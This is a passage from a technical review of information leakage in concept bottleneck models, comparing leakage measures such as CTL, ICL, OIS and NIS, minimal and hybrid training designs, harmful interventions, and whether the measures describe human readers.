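In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) retrained the knee x-ray models with one concept at a time. A predictor given the true value of a single concept had a root-mean-square error of 0.59 to 0.80 grades, compared with 0.16 for a predictor given the true values of all ten. Joint models with a single concept had errors of 0.44 to 0.50, almost as low as the 0.42 of a joint model with all ten. The single concept score in these joint models must have contained information about the grade that the concept's true value lacks.

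Margeloiu and colleagues blamed joint training and judged that sequential models performed about as well as the true concept. But the sequential model's error was slightly lower than the true concept's for nine of the ten concepts and equal for the tenth.

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that concept scores leak information under sequential training. They removed every 4 and 5 from a set of handwritten digits, then trained an encoder on two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". Both labels are always "no", so they provide no information about whether a digit is odd or even. A second network still predicted odd or even from the encoder's scores with 69% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. That accuracy requires at least 0.11 bits of information. The "is a 4" score had a correlation of −0.72 with the main direction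 in which the images vary, and that direction alone predicts odd or even with 86% accuracy.

Another test used meaningless concepts, each recording which side of a random plane an image's pixel values fell on. With 100 of these concepts, predictions of odd or even were 92.4% accurate from the scores and 78.3% accurate from the binary values. The binary values are the true labels of these concepts, so only the 14-point difference comes from information that the labels lack. Mahinpei and colleagues, however, take the 78.3% as a sign that hard (binary) concepts can leak too.

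### Leakage as conditional information

Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, define leakage as what the scores add about the target for someone who already knows the true labels:

$$I(Y;\hat{C}|C) = H(Y|C) - H(Y|C,\hat{C}).$$

For the four birds, this is $1 - 0 = 1$ bit. They also suggest dividing by the missing information, $I(Y;X|C)$, to get the share of it that the scores contain. Here that share is 100%.

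The estimate takes two classifiers:

1. Train one classifier to predict the target from the true labels.
2. Train another to predict it from the labels and the scores together.
3. Rescale each classifier's logits by a single number so that its confidence better matches its accuracy. Without this step, an overconfident classifier would have a high log loss even if most of its answers were right.
4. Subtract the second classifier's log loss from the first's.

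Makonnen and colleagues tested the method on artificial data with 500 or 2,500 features per example. The first $b$ features determined 50 or 200 true concepts, and the remaining features supplied the leakage. The target had five classes and depended on both. They computed the scores with a formula instead of a trained encoder so that they could control the leakage. As $b$ rises, fewer features remain to leak, so the estimate should fall. They tried 30 values of $b$, with 500 to 10,000 examples, two levels of noise and three kinds of classifier, and averaged each result over five runs.

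The estimate fell in nearly every setting, but how steadily depended on the classifier. XGBoost, which builds decision trees one after another to correct the errors of earlier ones, gave the clearest trend. A network with one hidden layer did reasonably well with little noise but became erratic in harder settings. Random forests, which average many separately grown trees, often gave small estimates that barely changed with $b$. The trend was also steadier with 2,500 features than with 500, and the estimates were generally higher with 50 concepts than with 200.

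This design ranks the leakage levels but doesn't give their true size in bits. It can therefore show that the estimate rises as leakage rises, but an estimate of 0.3 bits could still be far from the true value.

### The classifier behind the estimate

Both log losses come from fitted classifiers, so in practice the result is a difference in usable information. Conditional probing with the true concepts as the baseline estimates the same quantity, and both depend on the classifier family in the same way.

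Some estimates were negative, most often with random forests, although mutual information cannot be negative. Makonnen and colleagues attribute this to noise and the small number of runs. Overfitting probably also contributes. In the smallest datasets, the second classifier had only 350 training examples and up to 200 more inputs than the first, so it could easily learn chance patterns that raised its loss on new data.

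A weak classifier can also make the estimate too high. Take the earlier example of two species, where species A has exactly one of two concepts and species B has both or neither. A jointly trained encoder might produce these scores:

| Concepts present | Species | First score | Second score | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | B | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| First only | A | 0.95 | 0.40 | 1.35 |
| Second only | A | 0.40 | 0.95 | 1.35 |
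| Both | B | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.20 |

Every score is on the correct side of one half. The true labels already determine the species, so $I(Y;\hat{C}|C)$ is zero. However, a logistic classifier extracts no information about the species from the labels but the whole bit from the scores, because the scores sum to more than 1.3 only for species A. The method would therefore report 1 bit of leakage with logistic classifiers, but none with classifiers that can learn the exclusive-or rule.

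Which result is more useful depends on the question. The logistic result shows that a linear label predictor relies on something in the scores other than the concepts' true values, but it does not show that the concept set is incomplete.

### Comparing each score with its own label

Parisini and colleagues, who distinguished hard, soft and logit models, propose two scores that do not condition on the true labels. The concepts-task leakage score (CTL) measures how much more information each concept score has about the target than its true label has. The interconcept leakage score (ICL) measures how much more information two concept scores have about each other than their labels have. Before normalisation, they are

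$$\text{CTL} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i \max\left(0,\; I(\hat{C}_i;Y) - I(C_i;Y)\right),$$

$$\text{ICL} = \frac{1}{k(k-1)}\sum_{i \ne j} \max\left(0,\; I(\hat{C}_i;\hat{C}_j) - I(C_i;C_j)\right).$$

Dividing the information by an entropy then makes the values comparable between targets and concepts with different amounts of uncertainty.

In the example with species A and B, either score alone identifies the combination of concepts, and so the species, while neither label alone provides any information about the species. Without normalisation, CTL is therefore 1 bit and ICL is 2 bits, even though Makonnen and colleagues' measure is zero. The same could happen with the cleaned CUB labels. If they determine the species, $I(Y;\hat{C}|C)$ is zero for any model, but CTL would still be high if the "black wings" score alone identified most species.

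The two approaches can also disagree in the other direction. Suppose a hard model marks the wings of crows as black but never those of ravens. Its binary score carries 0.81 bits of information about the four species, less than the label's 1 bit, so CTL is zero. But someone who knows the true wing colour can tell a crow from a raven by whether the model made a mistake, so $I(Y;\hat{C}|C)$ is 0.5 bits. Rounding scores to 0 or 1 therefore doesn't prevent leakage if the encoder's errors depend on the species.

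Leakage can make a correct intervention harmful. When both concepts are present in the example, the scores sum to 1.20 and the model correctly predicts species B. If a person confirms that the first concept is present and sets its score to 1, the sum rises to 1.60 and the prediction changes to species A. Parisini and colleagues report that CTL and ICL strongly predict how models behave under intervention, better than earlier measures do.

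Both scores require an estimate of mutual information for continuous values. *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) uses nearest-neighbour estimators, which use the distances between data points to infer how densely values are packed. It applies CTL and ICL to ten models trained on animal photographs to differ in their concept scores, and finds that the added diversity did not increase leakage. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses a smooth density estimate instead, so that a version of CTL can serve as a training penalty.

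Some smoothing is unavoidable, because the exact mutual information of continuous scores can be infinite, or can reach the maximum the dataset allows regardless of what the scores represent. CTL and ICL therefore depend on the estimator's settings as well as the model, and values from different estimators may not be comparable.

### Oracle and niche impurity

An earlier pair of measures avoids estimating mutual information. In *Towards Robust Metrics for Concept Representation Evaluation*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2023) train small networks to predict the true concepts from the scores and measure the networks' AUC, where 0.5 is chance.

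For the oracle impurity score (OIS), one network predicts the label of concept $j$ from the score of concept $i$, for every pair $i, j$. The results form a table $\hat{P}$. A second table $P$ uses the true label of concept $i$ instead of its score. Then

$$\text{OIS} = \frac{2}{k}\,\|\hat{P} - P\|_F,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The subtraction allows for concepts that really do go together. Black wings are evidence of a black tail, for example, and a score for the wings should reflect that.

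The niche impurity score (NIS) measures information spread over several scores. For each concept, one removes the scores whose correlation with it exceeds a threshold and tries to predict the concept from the rest. The NIS is the AUC of these predictions, averaged over all concepts and over thresholds from 0 to 1.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested the OIS and NIS on two artificial sets of scores for five correlated concepts. In the pure set, each score was a random number between 0.95 and 1 for "yes" and between 0 and 0.05 for "no". In the impure set, they divided each of these ranges into 16 parts and used the choice of part to encode the other four concepts. The OIS rose from 4.7% for the pure set to 22.6% for the impure set, and the NIS rose from 66.3% to 72.4%. The mutual information gap, an existing measure, was 99.93% for both sets.

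A network that could decode the 16 parts perfectly would have produced an OIS of about 75%, so the small networks recovered only a fraction of the available information. Like usable information, the OIS depends on the network used for decoding. The pure set's NIS of 66% also shows that 50% is the right baseline only for independent concepts, because correlated concepts help predict one another even without leakage.

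A high OIS does not always mean leakage, because the formula also counts information that a score should have but lacks. With five independent concepts, an encoder that gave every image the same scores would leak nothing but would have an OIS of 45%, twice that of the impure set.

The impurity scores identified models that responded badly to corrections. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compared two models that had similar accuracy on simple images, one using probabilities as concept scores and the other using logits. Correcting randomly chosen concepts made the probability model more accurate and the logit model, which had higher OIS and NIS, much less accurate. Because the two models needed different methods of correction, the researchers repeated the test with two logit models that differed only in the size of the label predictor. The model with the smaller predictor was more impure and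 became less accurate when concepts were corrected.

### Causes of leakage

Parisini and colleagues identify four main causes: representations that can hold more than the concept's value, incomplete concept sets, a label predictor of the wrong form, and weak concept supervision. Other experiments support each of them.

More expressive representations tend to leak more. *Measuring What Matters* (2026), a benchmark for concept bottleneck models, reports a CTL of 0.098 and an ICL of 0.024 for a model that represents each concept by a vector, compared with 0.052 and 0.012 for an ordinary one. Each model was trained only once for this comparison, so the differences could partly be chance. Mahinpei and colleagues found a similar effect when each concept was represented by a single number. In an artificial task where the true concepts gave an accuracy of 74.5%, unrestricted scores gave 95.9% and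 scores passed through a sigmoid gave 89.5%. A sigmoid is reversible, so it probably just made the leaked information harder for the second network to use.

When the concept set is incomplete, the target loss rewards the encoder for putting the missing information into the concept scores. Mahinpei and colleagues used three independent yes-or-no concepts, with a target that is true when at least two of them are. The true values of any two concepts predict the target with an AUC of at most 0.875. A joint model with scores for only two concepts reached 0.999, and each score also predicted the third concept with an AUC of about 0.75. Adding a spare, unlabelled score did not prevent this leakage, because it did not reliably capture the missing concept. Even with all three concepts labelled, each score predicted the other two with AUCs of 0.63 to 0.67. Espinosa Zarlenga has since defended some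 leakage, while Almudévar and colleagues train models to remove it.

The scores for species A and B illustrate the third cause. A linear predictor cannot compute exclusive-or from the true concepts, so joint training rewards an encoder that does part of the calculation and puts the result in the scores. Adding concepts would not help, since the set is already complete. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that shrinking the label predictor raised the OIS, though shrinking the encoder had a much larger effect.

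Concept supervision is weak when $\lambda$, the weight on the concept loss in joint training, is small. Mahinpei and colleagues' two-score model was more than 90% accurate for every $\lambda$ they tried up to 0.1, although the true concept values alone allow at most 75% accuracy. In a preliminary test with trained models, Makonnen and colleagues found that their estimate of the extra information fell as $\lambda$ rose.

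Misleading training data can add to the problem. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues gave 75% of the images in one dataset a background colour that matched their class. A model trained on these images still recognised the concepts in ordinary images but often predicted the wrong class, even though the concepts fully determine the class. Its impurity scores were much higher than those of a model trained on the original images. The background colour, which was not a labelled concept, indicated the class in the training data and therefore, indirectly, the concepts.

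### What each measure detects

The following table assumes independent concepts and classifiers or estimators good enough to find whatever is there.

| What the scores contain | $I(Y;\hat{C}\mid C)$ | CTL | ICL | OIS | NIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One score also has a relevant detail that no concept names | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| One score also has another concept, and the labels determine the target | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
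| Two scores share a detail, such as brightness, that is irrelevant to the target and the concepts | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Two scores jointly have a relevant detail that no concept names | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Two scores jointly have a third concept, and the labels determine the target | No | No | No | No | Yes |

In the second row, CTL detects the leak only if the other concept helps to predict the target.

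The last two rows use the one-time pad. Suppose the fine variation in one score encodes an irrelevant bit $N$, and the fine variation in another encodes $N$ XOR $U$, where $U$ is whether the bird is a crow or a raven. Neither score alone contains any information about $U$, and the two scores are independent of each other, so CTL, ICL and the OIS are all zero. A label predictor that receives both scores can recover $U$ completely. The NIS can detect this split only if $U$ is a labelled concept. Makonnen and colleagues' measure uses all the scores together, so it detects the split whenever the labels leave $U$ uncertain, provided the classifier can learn XOR. Nobody has shown that trained models hide information this thoroughly, but Mahinpei and colleagues' two-score model spread its missing concept over both scores.

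The impurity scores are still used, for example in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026), but they cannot show which part of an image a concept score comes from. An encoder might predict wing colour from the beak and be right every time. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024) found that the OIS and NIS failed to separate models that relied heavily on the wrong region from models that did not, because both measures compare concept scores only with labels. The other three measures also use only concept scores, labels and the target, so they have the same limitation. Detecting this problem requires altering parts of the image and checking which concept scores change.

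The five measures also cannot detect information that bypasses the scores. One model in *Measuring What Matters* had the lowest leakage of the four tested, with a CTL of 0.0017 and an ICL of zero, because it predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts.

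## Whether concept representations should carry only their concepts

Researchers who agree on how to measure leakage still disagree about whether to remove it. Almudévar and colleagues argue that a concept's score should contain only the concept, and that ordinary training does not ensure this. The concept loss penalises an incorrect "black wings" score, but nothing in the training objective penalises the score for also containing the bird's species, its pose or the snow behind it. In the worst case, a single score could encode the entire photograph and still have a perfect concept loss.

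They see two harms when a concept's score carries other information. Someone who knows the concept's value can't fully explain the score, and someone who overwrites the score to correct the value for wings also erases the other information.

### A penalty on everything except the concept

Their alternative, the minimal concept bottleneck model, adds a third term to joint training. Let $Z_j$ be the representation of concept $C_j$, which for a yes-or-no concept can be a single number. Training minimises

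$$L_Y + \beta\sum_j L_{C_j} + \gamma\sum_j L_{Z_j}.$$

- $L_Y$ is the loss from predicting the target from all the representations together. Lowering it raises $I(Z;Y)$.
- $L_{C_j}$ is the loss from predicting $C_j$ from $Z_j$ alone. Lowering it raises $I(Z_j;C_j)$, so the representation keeps its concept.
- $L_{Z_j}$ is the loss from predicting in the opposite direction, from $C_j$ to $Z_j$. Lowering it reduces $I(Z_j;X|C_j)$, the information about the photograph that the representation contains beyond the concept.

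The representation head makes the last prediction. For a yes-or-no concept, it predicts 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. The encoder outputs a number $f_j(x)$ and adds Gaussian noise with a variance of 1, and $L_{Z_j}$ is the squared distance between $f_j(x)$ and the head's prediction. If an encoder outputs 3 for crows and 2 for ravens, $L_{Z_j}$ therefore penalizes the output for ravens, although both numbers clearly indicate black wings. A person intervenes by setting the representation to 3 or −3, instead of using the percentile rule that Koh and colleagues needed.

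The squared distance works because, apart from constants, it equals the left side of

$$\mathbb{E}\left[D\big(p(z_j|x)\,\|\,q(z_j|c_j)\big)\right] = I(Z_j;X|C_j) + \mathbb{E}\left[D\big(p(z_j|c_j)\,\|\,q(z_j|c_j)\big)\right],$$

where $p$ is the distribution that the encoder produces and $q$ is the head's prediction. The last term is never negative, so the penalty is an upper bound on the unwanted information. If it reaches zero, every black-winged bird has the same distribution of scores, whatever else the photograph shows. This rules out even a detail split between two scores like a one-time pad, because the random-looking half in the first score is already information about the photograph.

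A scrambled list of attributes can be minimal sufficient for the target. The penalty also avoids this weakness, because each representation has to be minimal sufficient for its own named concept and the head fixes the values it should take.

However, the penalty can reach zero in a useful model only if the photograph fully determines the concept. Suppose black wings are 80% likely given one kind of photograph and 20% likely given another. Black-winged birds then appear in both kinds, so a penalty of zero would require the same distribution of scores for both, and the scores would contain no information about whether the wings are black. In practice, $\gamma$ sets the compromise between a low penalty and informative scores.

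### Leakage and accuracy in minimal models

Almudévar and colleagues tested the method on five datasets, withholding some task-relevant attributes from the concept set in each. MPI3D and Shapes3D contain images of simple objects with known properties, and the target is the object's shape. The withheld attributes are the object's horizontal position in MPI3D and the floor and wall colours in Shapes3D. For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a language model supplied 143 attributes, and they used 64 as concepts. For CUB, they took the concepts from 12 randomly chosen groups of attributes and withheld 15 groups. For AwA2, a set of animal photographs, they kept 20 of 85 attributes.

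They measured leakage by comparing predictions from the true concepts with and without the representations, as Makonnen and colleagues do, but they predicted the withheld attributes instead of the target. The leakage columns below give the reduction in log loss as a percentage of the attribute's entropy. "Low" and "high" refer to the weight $\gamma$ in the minimal model.

| Dataset | Leakage, ordinary (%) | Leakage, low (%) | Leakage, high (%) | Accuracy, ordinary (%) | Accuracy, low (%) | Accuracy, high (%) |
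|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 28.1 | 10.7 | 0.0 | 99.9 | 92.7 | 24.9 |
| Shapes3D | 18.1 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 30.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.5 | 18.0 | 17.6 | 73.8 | 72.4 | 70.5 |
| CUB | 3.8 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 77.6 | 78.3 | 73.5 |
| AwA2 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 91.1 | 90.6 | 88.7 |

On the two simple datasets, a high $\gamma$ eliminated the leakage but also most of the accuracy. The remaining concepts carry little information about shape. Two other designs in the comparison, which restrict the information after the representations rather than in them, reached only 24.2% and 29.7% accuracy. On CIFAR-10, even the highest $\gamma$ removed hardly any leakage, and Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that complete removal is difficult for varied images. CUB and AwA2 had little leakage to remove, and the differences on CUB are similar in size to the variation between runs.

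The Shapes3D result for a low $\gamma$ shows a weakness in the measure. The concepts alone support an accuracy of about 30%, but the model classified every shape correctly, so its representations must still have contained the shape. The measured leakage was only 2.5% because the measure tests for floor and wall colours, whereas an encoder can extract the shape directly from the image. Makonnen and colleagues' estimate should have detected this leakage.

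Ordinary models also kept details unrelated to the task. In Shapes3D, their representations reduced uncertainty about the object's orientation by 20.6%, compared with 0% for the minimal model at every $\gamma$. Removing such details need not lower task accuracy. Concept accuracy also barely changed, falling from 96.3% to 95.8% on CUB at the highest $\gamma$.

In intervention tests, correcting several concepts sometimes raised the ordinary model's error. Minimal models with a low or medium $\gamma$ did best, especially when only some concepts had been corrected, while a higher $\gamma$ helped more as the number of corrections grew. On AwA2, where no method leaked much, all methods responded almost identically to interventions. Interventions had little effect on MPI3D and Shapes3D because the concepts predicted shape so poorly.

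A developer can't measure leakage about attributes that nobody has labelled, which makes it hard to choose $\gamma$. Almudévar and colleagues suggest using the oracle impurity score (OIS) as a guide, since it needs only the concept labels. Its rank correlation with their leakage measure was between 0.66 and 0.90 on the five datasets.

### A penalty on all information about the input

*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* also compresses the concept layer, but it penalises $I(X;\hat{C})$, all the information that the scores contain about the input, rather than only what goes beyond the concepts. Because the encoder computes the scores from the input,

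$$I(X;\hat{C}) = I(C;\hat{C}) + I(X;\hat{C}|C).$$

The penalty therefore covers the concepts' own information as well as the leakage, and the concept loss has to keep the former from disappearing.

The two methods treat task-relevant leakage differently. In the toy bird world, a "black wings" score that identifies the species contains one leaked bit. One method's objective adds 1 for each bit about the target and subtracts $\beta$ for each bit about the input. With $\beta = 0.5$, the value in the main experiments, the leaked bit adds 1 and subtracts 0.5, so the ideal solution keeps it. The objective discourages detail that helps with neither the target nor the concepts. A minimal concept bottleneck model with a large enough $\gamma$ would discard the leaked bit too.

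The paper derives two training losses from this objective. Both require the encoder to output a mean and a standard deviation for each concept's logit, then sample the logit from the normal distribution they define.

- IB$_E$ adds $\beta$ times an estimate of $I(X;\hat{C})$ to the usual target and concept losses. The estimate compares how probable a set of logits is for its own image with how probable it is across other randomly drawn images.
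- IB$_B$ replaces the mutual information with a bound. Its loss is the target loss plus $(1-\beta)$ times the difference between the concept loss and the entropy of the concept scores. In practice, the entropy is the sum of the logarithms of the standard deviations, so the loss favours noisier scores.

IB$_B$ initially trained poorly, with a class accuracy of 60.8% on CUB. Accuracy rose to 72.6% once the entropy term could no longer change the image network.

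Both losses mostly improved accuracy. For a jointly trained model with soft scores, class accuracy on CUB rose from 70.8% to 72.7% with IB$_B$ and 72.6% with IB$_E$. On aPY, which has 32 classes of everyday objects, it rose from 79.7% to 85.0% and 86.0%. Results on AwA2 were mixed. On CUB, the same model's OIS fell from 4.7% to 2.0%, and its accuracy rose steadily as a simulated expert corrected more groups of concepts, without the dips seen in the ordinary model.

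It is less clear that compression caused these gains. In the jointly trained soft model, the estimated $I(X;\hat{C})$ was higher with the penalty than without it. The paper's explanation is that ordinary models "over-compress" and lose useful features. Varying $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.9 also barely changed class accuracy on CUB, which stayed between 72.2% and 72.9%. The comparison omitted $\beta = 0$, which would have shown how much of the improvement came from adding noise to the scores.

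The same paper tested what happens when concepts are missing. Removing the half of the CUB concepts that were most informative about the species raised the ordinary model's OIS to 16.3%. With either penalty, the OIS rose to about 13%, nearly three times the ordinary model's score with the complete set. A penalty reduced this leakage, but the missing concepts had a much larger effect.

### The case for benign leakage

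Espinosa Zarlenga argues that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake because concept sets are usually incomplete, so a representation that contains only the concepts loses accuracy. He cites user studies in which people were unwilling to give up accuracy for interpretability. A practical model therefore has to get the missing information, $I(Y;X|C)$, from somewhere else, and he proposes controlling where the model puts it.

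He divides each concept's representation into a part $\bar{C}_i$, which an intervention changes, and a residual $R_i$, which an intervention leaves alone. Leakage is benign if it meets two conditions:

- Sufficiency requires $I(Y;R|C) \approx I(Y;X|C)$, so that the residuals contain what the concepts omit about the target.
- Localisation requires $I(Y;\bar{C}_i|R_i,\hat{C}_{-i}) \approx I(Y;C_i|C_{-i})$, where the subscript $-i$ means all concepts except $i$. The part that an intervention changes must add as much about the target as the true concept does.

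In the toy world, suppose the only concept is "black wings" and the residual is 1 for ravens and blue jays and 0 for crows and cardinals. The concept and the residual each supply one of the two bits needed to identify the species, so both conditions hold. If the residual instead encoded the species, sufficiency would still hold but localisation would fail, because the wing concept would add no further information. The label predictor might then not use the wing score, in which case correcting that score would not change the prediction.

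To encourage sufficiency, Espinosa Zarlenga adds the task loss under full intervention to the training objective:

$$L_{\text{int}} = \mathbb{E}\left[L_Y\big(f(g(x\,|\,C:=c)),\,y\big)\right].$$

Here $g(x\,|\,C:=c)$ is the encoder's output after every concept has received its true value. If interventions leave the residual unchanged and the label predictor can express the true probabilities, the lowest loss that the predictor can achieve is

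$$H(Y|C,R) = H(Y|C) - I(Y;R|C).$$

Training cannot change $H(Y|C)$, so minimising the loss maximises the information about $Y$ that the residual adds to the true concepts. Independent training, in which the label predictor learns from true labels, is the limiting case where this loss outweighs all others.

Localisation is harder to train for directly. Espinosa Zarlenga hypothesises that it arises anyway, because networks tend to learn simple solutions. During training, the true concept values appear in fixed positions, and using them there is simpler than encoding the same information again elsewhere. As evidence, he trained a network with no concept loss but overwrote 22 of its neurons with true concept values when calculating $L_{\text{int}}$. Those neurons' own outputs came to predict the corresponding concepts with an average ROC-AUC of 80.8%.

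### The test with 22 concepts

For his main experiment, Espinosa Zarlenga kept a random 7 of the 28 CUB attribute groups, which left 22 concepts. He compared an independently trained model with a hybrid model, whose linear label predictor receives the 22 concept scores and 500 unlabelled activations. He trained the hybrid model with a weight of 5 on $L_{\text{int}}$.

| Measure | Hybrid model | Independent model |
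|---|---|---|
| Task accuracy | 73.31% | 47.61% |
| Average concept ROC-AUC | 93.65% | 93.90% |

Correcting concepts also made the hybrid model more accurate. After several corrections, it did better than the independent model did with all 22 concepts corrected, so it was using information that the concepts lack.

He then compared the inputs with the five largest weights for each species in the two label predictors. On average, the predictors shared 4.31 of the five. Two independent models trained from different random seeds shared 4.45, while a hybrid model trained without $L_{\text{int}}$ shared only 2.01 with the independent model. He concludes that the hybrid model uses concepts much as the independent one does, and asks why only the independent model should count as interpretable.

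Without $L_{\text{int}}$ or a similar training method, several leaky models stopped benefiting from corrections on this task. All of them benefited with the full set of 112 concepts, some only slightly. $L_{\text{int}}$ fixed the problem where interventions left the leaked information intact. It worked less well where a concept had only a single score. Overwriting that score also erases the information leaked into it. With 9 of the 85 AwA2 concepts, jointly trained single-score models beat the independent model before corrections, but their accuracy fell when a simulated expert corrected them.

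### What the proxies show about following a prediction

These results refute the claim that leakage always prevents useful interventions. They are weaker evidence that someone could follow the hybrid model's predictions from its concepts. The concept ROC-AUC measures only the 22 named scores and would be just as high if the label predictor ignored them. For at least a quarter of the birds, the hybrid model was right and the independent model was wrong, and the named concepts probably explain few of those extra successes.

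The comparison of weights also doesn't show how much the other 500 inputs matter. Five weights of 2 on scores between 0 and 1 can contribute at most 10 to a species' logit. Five hundred weights of 0.05 on activations of 1 contribute 25, but none of them would appear among the top five. The ranking also depends on scale, since multiplying an activation by ten and dividing its weight by ten can change the ranking without changing any prediction. The overlap does show that $L_{\text{int}}$ makes the predictor weight the named concepts in a familiar way. A more direct test would be to predict the hybrid model's output from its concept scores alone, and then measure how much the log loss falls when the reader also receives the residual.

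Espinosa Zarlenga acknowledges that these are proxies and says he uses them because earlier work did. He also argues that a partial explanation is still useful, and that a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions either when its concept set is incomplete. The concepts in such a model can't fully explain which species is correct, but they can fully explain what the model predicts. If its linear predictor receives only 22 scores, those scores and the weights account for every prediction, including the mistakes. The hybrid model is more accurate, but its named concepts account for less of its predictions.

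The 26-point difference also overstates how much accuracy is lost by removing leakage. The independent model's label predictor learned from true concept labels but received imperfect scores, so some of its errors came from mistaken concepts rather than missing ones. It also was not a minimal concept bottleneck model. Almudévar and colleagues' minimal model lost almost no accuracy on CUB at a medium $\gamma$ (77.4%, compared with 77.6%), although it had 12 groups of attributes instead of 7 and the leakage had fallen only from 3.8% to 2.8%. On Shapes3D, where the concepts carried little information about the target, removing the leakage lowered accuracy by 70 points.

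### Harm from correct interventions

In a later paper, *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), including Espinosa Zarlenga, show that his two conditions do not guarantee helpful interventions. They call a correction harmful if it raises the average task loss, and prove that the harm can be arbitrarily large even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency falls short by an arbitrarily small amount.

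Suppose, for example, that the right dose of a drug depends on a labelled concept and an unlabelled detail, each present in half of patients independently of the other. The dose is 10 mg if both are absent, 12 mg if both are present, 100 mg if only the detail is present, and 102 mg if only the concept is. The encoder gets both wrong for 5% of patients and both right for the rest. Its errors change the dose by only 2 mg, but if a doctor corrects the concept but not the residual, the dose is off by 90 mg. Localisation is exact, and the residual is only 0.29 bits short of sufficiency. The shortfall would be smaller if errors were rarer, and the harm would be greater if the doses were more widely spaced.

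Espinosa Zarlenga had already written that benign leakage is necessary for a model to be both accurate and open to correction, but not sufficient, because the label predictor matters too. In the example, training with $L_{\text{int}}$ would penalise the 90 mg errors. But with many concepts, $L_{\text{int}}$ only covers the case where someone corrects all of them, and a doctor or birdwatcher will usually check only a few. Verghese and colleagues report that $L_{\text{int}}$ reduces harm after full correction but does not reliably prevent it when only some concepts have been corrected, especially if the concept set is incomplete.

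They therefore add a loss that penalises any increase in task loss as corrections accumulate. If $\mathcal{R}_S$ is the average task loss after correcting the concepts in the set $S$, the goal is

$$\mathcal{R}_{S \cup \{i\}} \le \mathcal{R}_S$$

for every set $S$ and every further concept $i$. Training with both losses made harmful partial corrections substantially rarer and less severe, while concept and task accuracy held up. This is a guarantee about averages, so a correct intervention could still make the prediction worse for an individual patient.

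### The aim that each design serves

A minimal concept bottleneck model suits someone who needs every prediction to follow from named concepts, such as an auditor checking which features of an x-ray affect a grade. Almudévar and colleagues argue that the resulting fall in accuracy is not a defect, because it shows that the model has stopped relying on unnamed information. A developer can also take the fall as a sign that the model needs more concepts. But a radiologist who needs the right grade gains little from a transparent model if its grades are usually wrong.

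For that radiologist, a hybrid model trained with $L_{\text{int}}$ and the penalty on harmful partial corrections is the better choice, as long as nobody presents its concept list as the full reason for a grade. The penalty on $I(X;\hat{C})$ suits a third case, where the concept set is nearly complete and the aim is to improve accuracy while reducing overlap between scores.

The first two designs can also be combined. Almudévar and colleagues propose, as future work, adding a component for task-relevant information outside the named concepts, which would leave the other components minimal. This is close to a hybrid model with clean concept scores. Their penalty would not stop the extra component from duplicating the named concepts, so the model would still need something like $L_{\text{int}}$ to make corrections to those concepts affect the prediction. The combined design would also leave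 in dispute whether a prediction may depend on the unnamed component at all.

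## Whether these measures describe human readers

Concepts are named so that people can read them, but every measure so far has used a trained model as the reader. For usable information, the reader is a set of functions that a computer fits to data. A human reader has limited attention, knows things that are not in the dataset, and learns while reading.

A classifier's usable information is neither an upper nor a lower bound on a person's. A linear probe over 5,000 features is one of the simplest models in machine learning, but nobody could compute a weighted sum of 5,000 numbers in their head. Conversely, a logistic reader extracts nothing from two concepts whose exclusive-or determines the species, while a person who knows the rule can apply it at a glance.

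A concept's name also affects how easily people can use it, but makes no difference to a classifier. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) explained the same scene classifier with concept labels from two different image collections. For a hockey arena, the most important concepts were "grandstand", "goal", "ice rink" and "scoreboard" with one collection, and "plaything" and "road" with the other. A fitted model can use either list, because it learns the weights from data. Someone who knows what a hockey arena looks like could use the first list immediately but would have to learn how the second relates to hockey.

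People may not even satisfy optional ignorance, the ability to disregard the concepts, although Frey and Ethayarajh state that people do. Someone who can't ignore a vivid but irrelevant detail may predict worse with it than without it, and an experiment would then measure negative usable information.

A person also may not use all the information they could. In *Use and usability*, a review of how several fields think about representation, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) separate four properties of an internal state: whether it carries information, whether the information is useful for a goal, whether its format is usable, and whether the system actually uses it. Their example of useful information in an unusable format is the output of the retina, which contains an object's identity but needs further processing before a linear decoder can extract it. Neuroscientists often treat linear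 decodability as the test of a usable format. That is a reasonable guess about what the next stage of a brain or network can use, but not necessarily about what a person can use when reading a list of concepts.

Frey and Ethayarajh define human-usable information by what people in the aggregate could do, rather than what a typical person would do, but experiments can only measure what people actually do.

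### How many concepts people can handle

Ramaswamy and colleagues tested how people cope with longer lists of concepts. They divided 125 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers into four groups. Three groups received explanations that were weighted sums of 8, 16 or 32 concepts. The fourth saw example images from each class instead.

Each participant saw ten photographs and guessed which of four scene types the classifier had predicted for each one. Before guessing, participants in the concept groups marked which concepts were present, and the interface used these marks to calculate a score for each scene type. The last column below gives the accuracy of the guesses for the group with example images. For the concept groups, it shows how often the highest-scoring scene type matched the classifier's prediction.

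| Explanation | Median time per photograph (seconds) | Present concepts recognised (%) | Prediction identified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 | 71.7 | 64.8 |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 | 61.0 | 63.2 |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 | 56.8 | 63.6 |
| Example images | 11.6 | – | 60.0 |

With more concepts, participants spent more time on each photograph but less on each concept, about 1.4 seconds with 32 concepts compared with 2.2 seconds with 8. They also missed a larger share of the concepts that were present.

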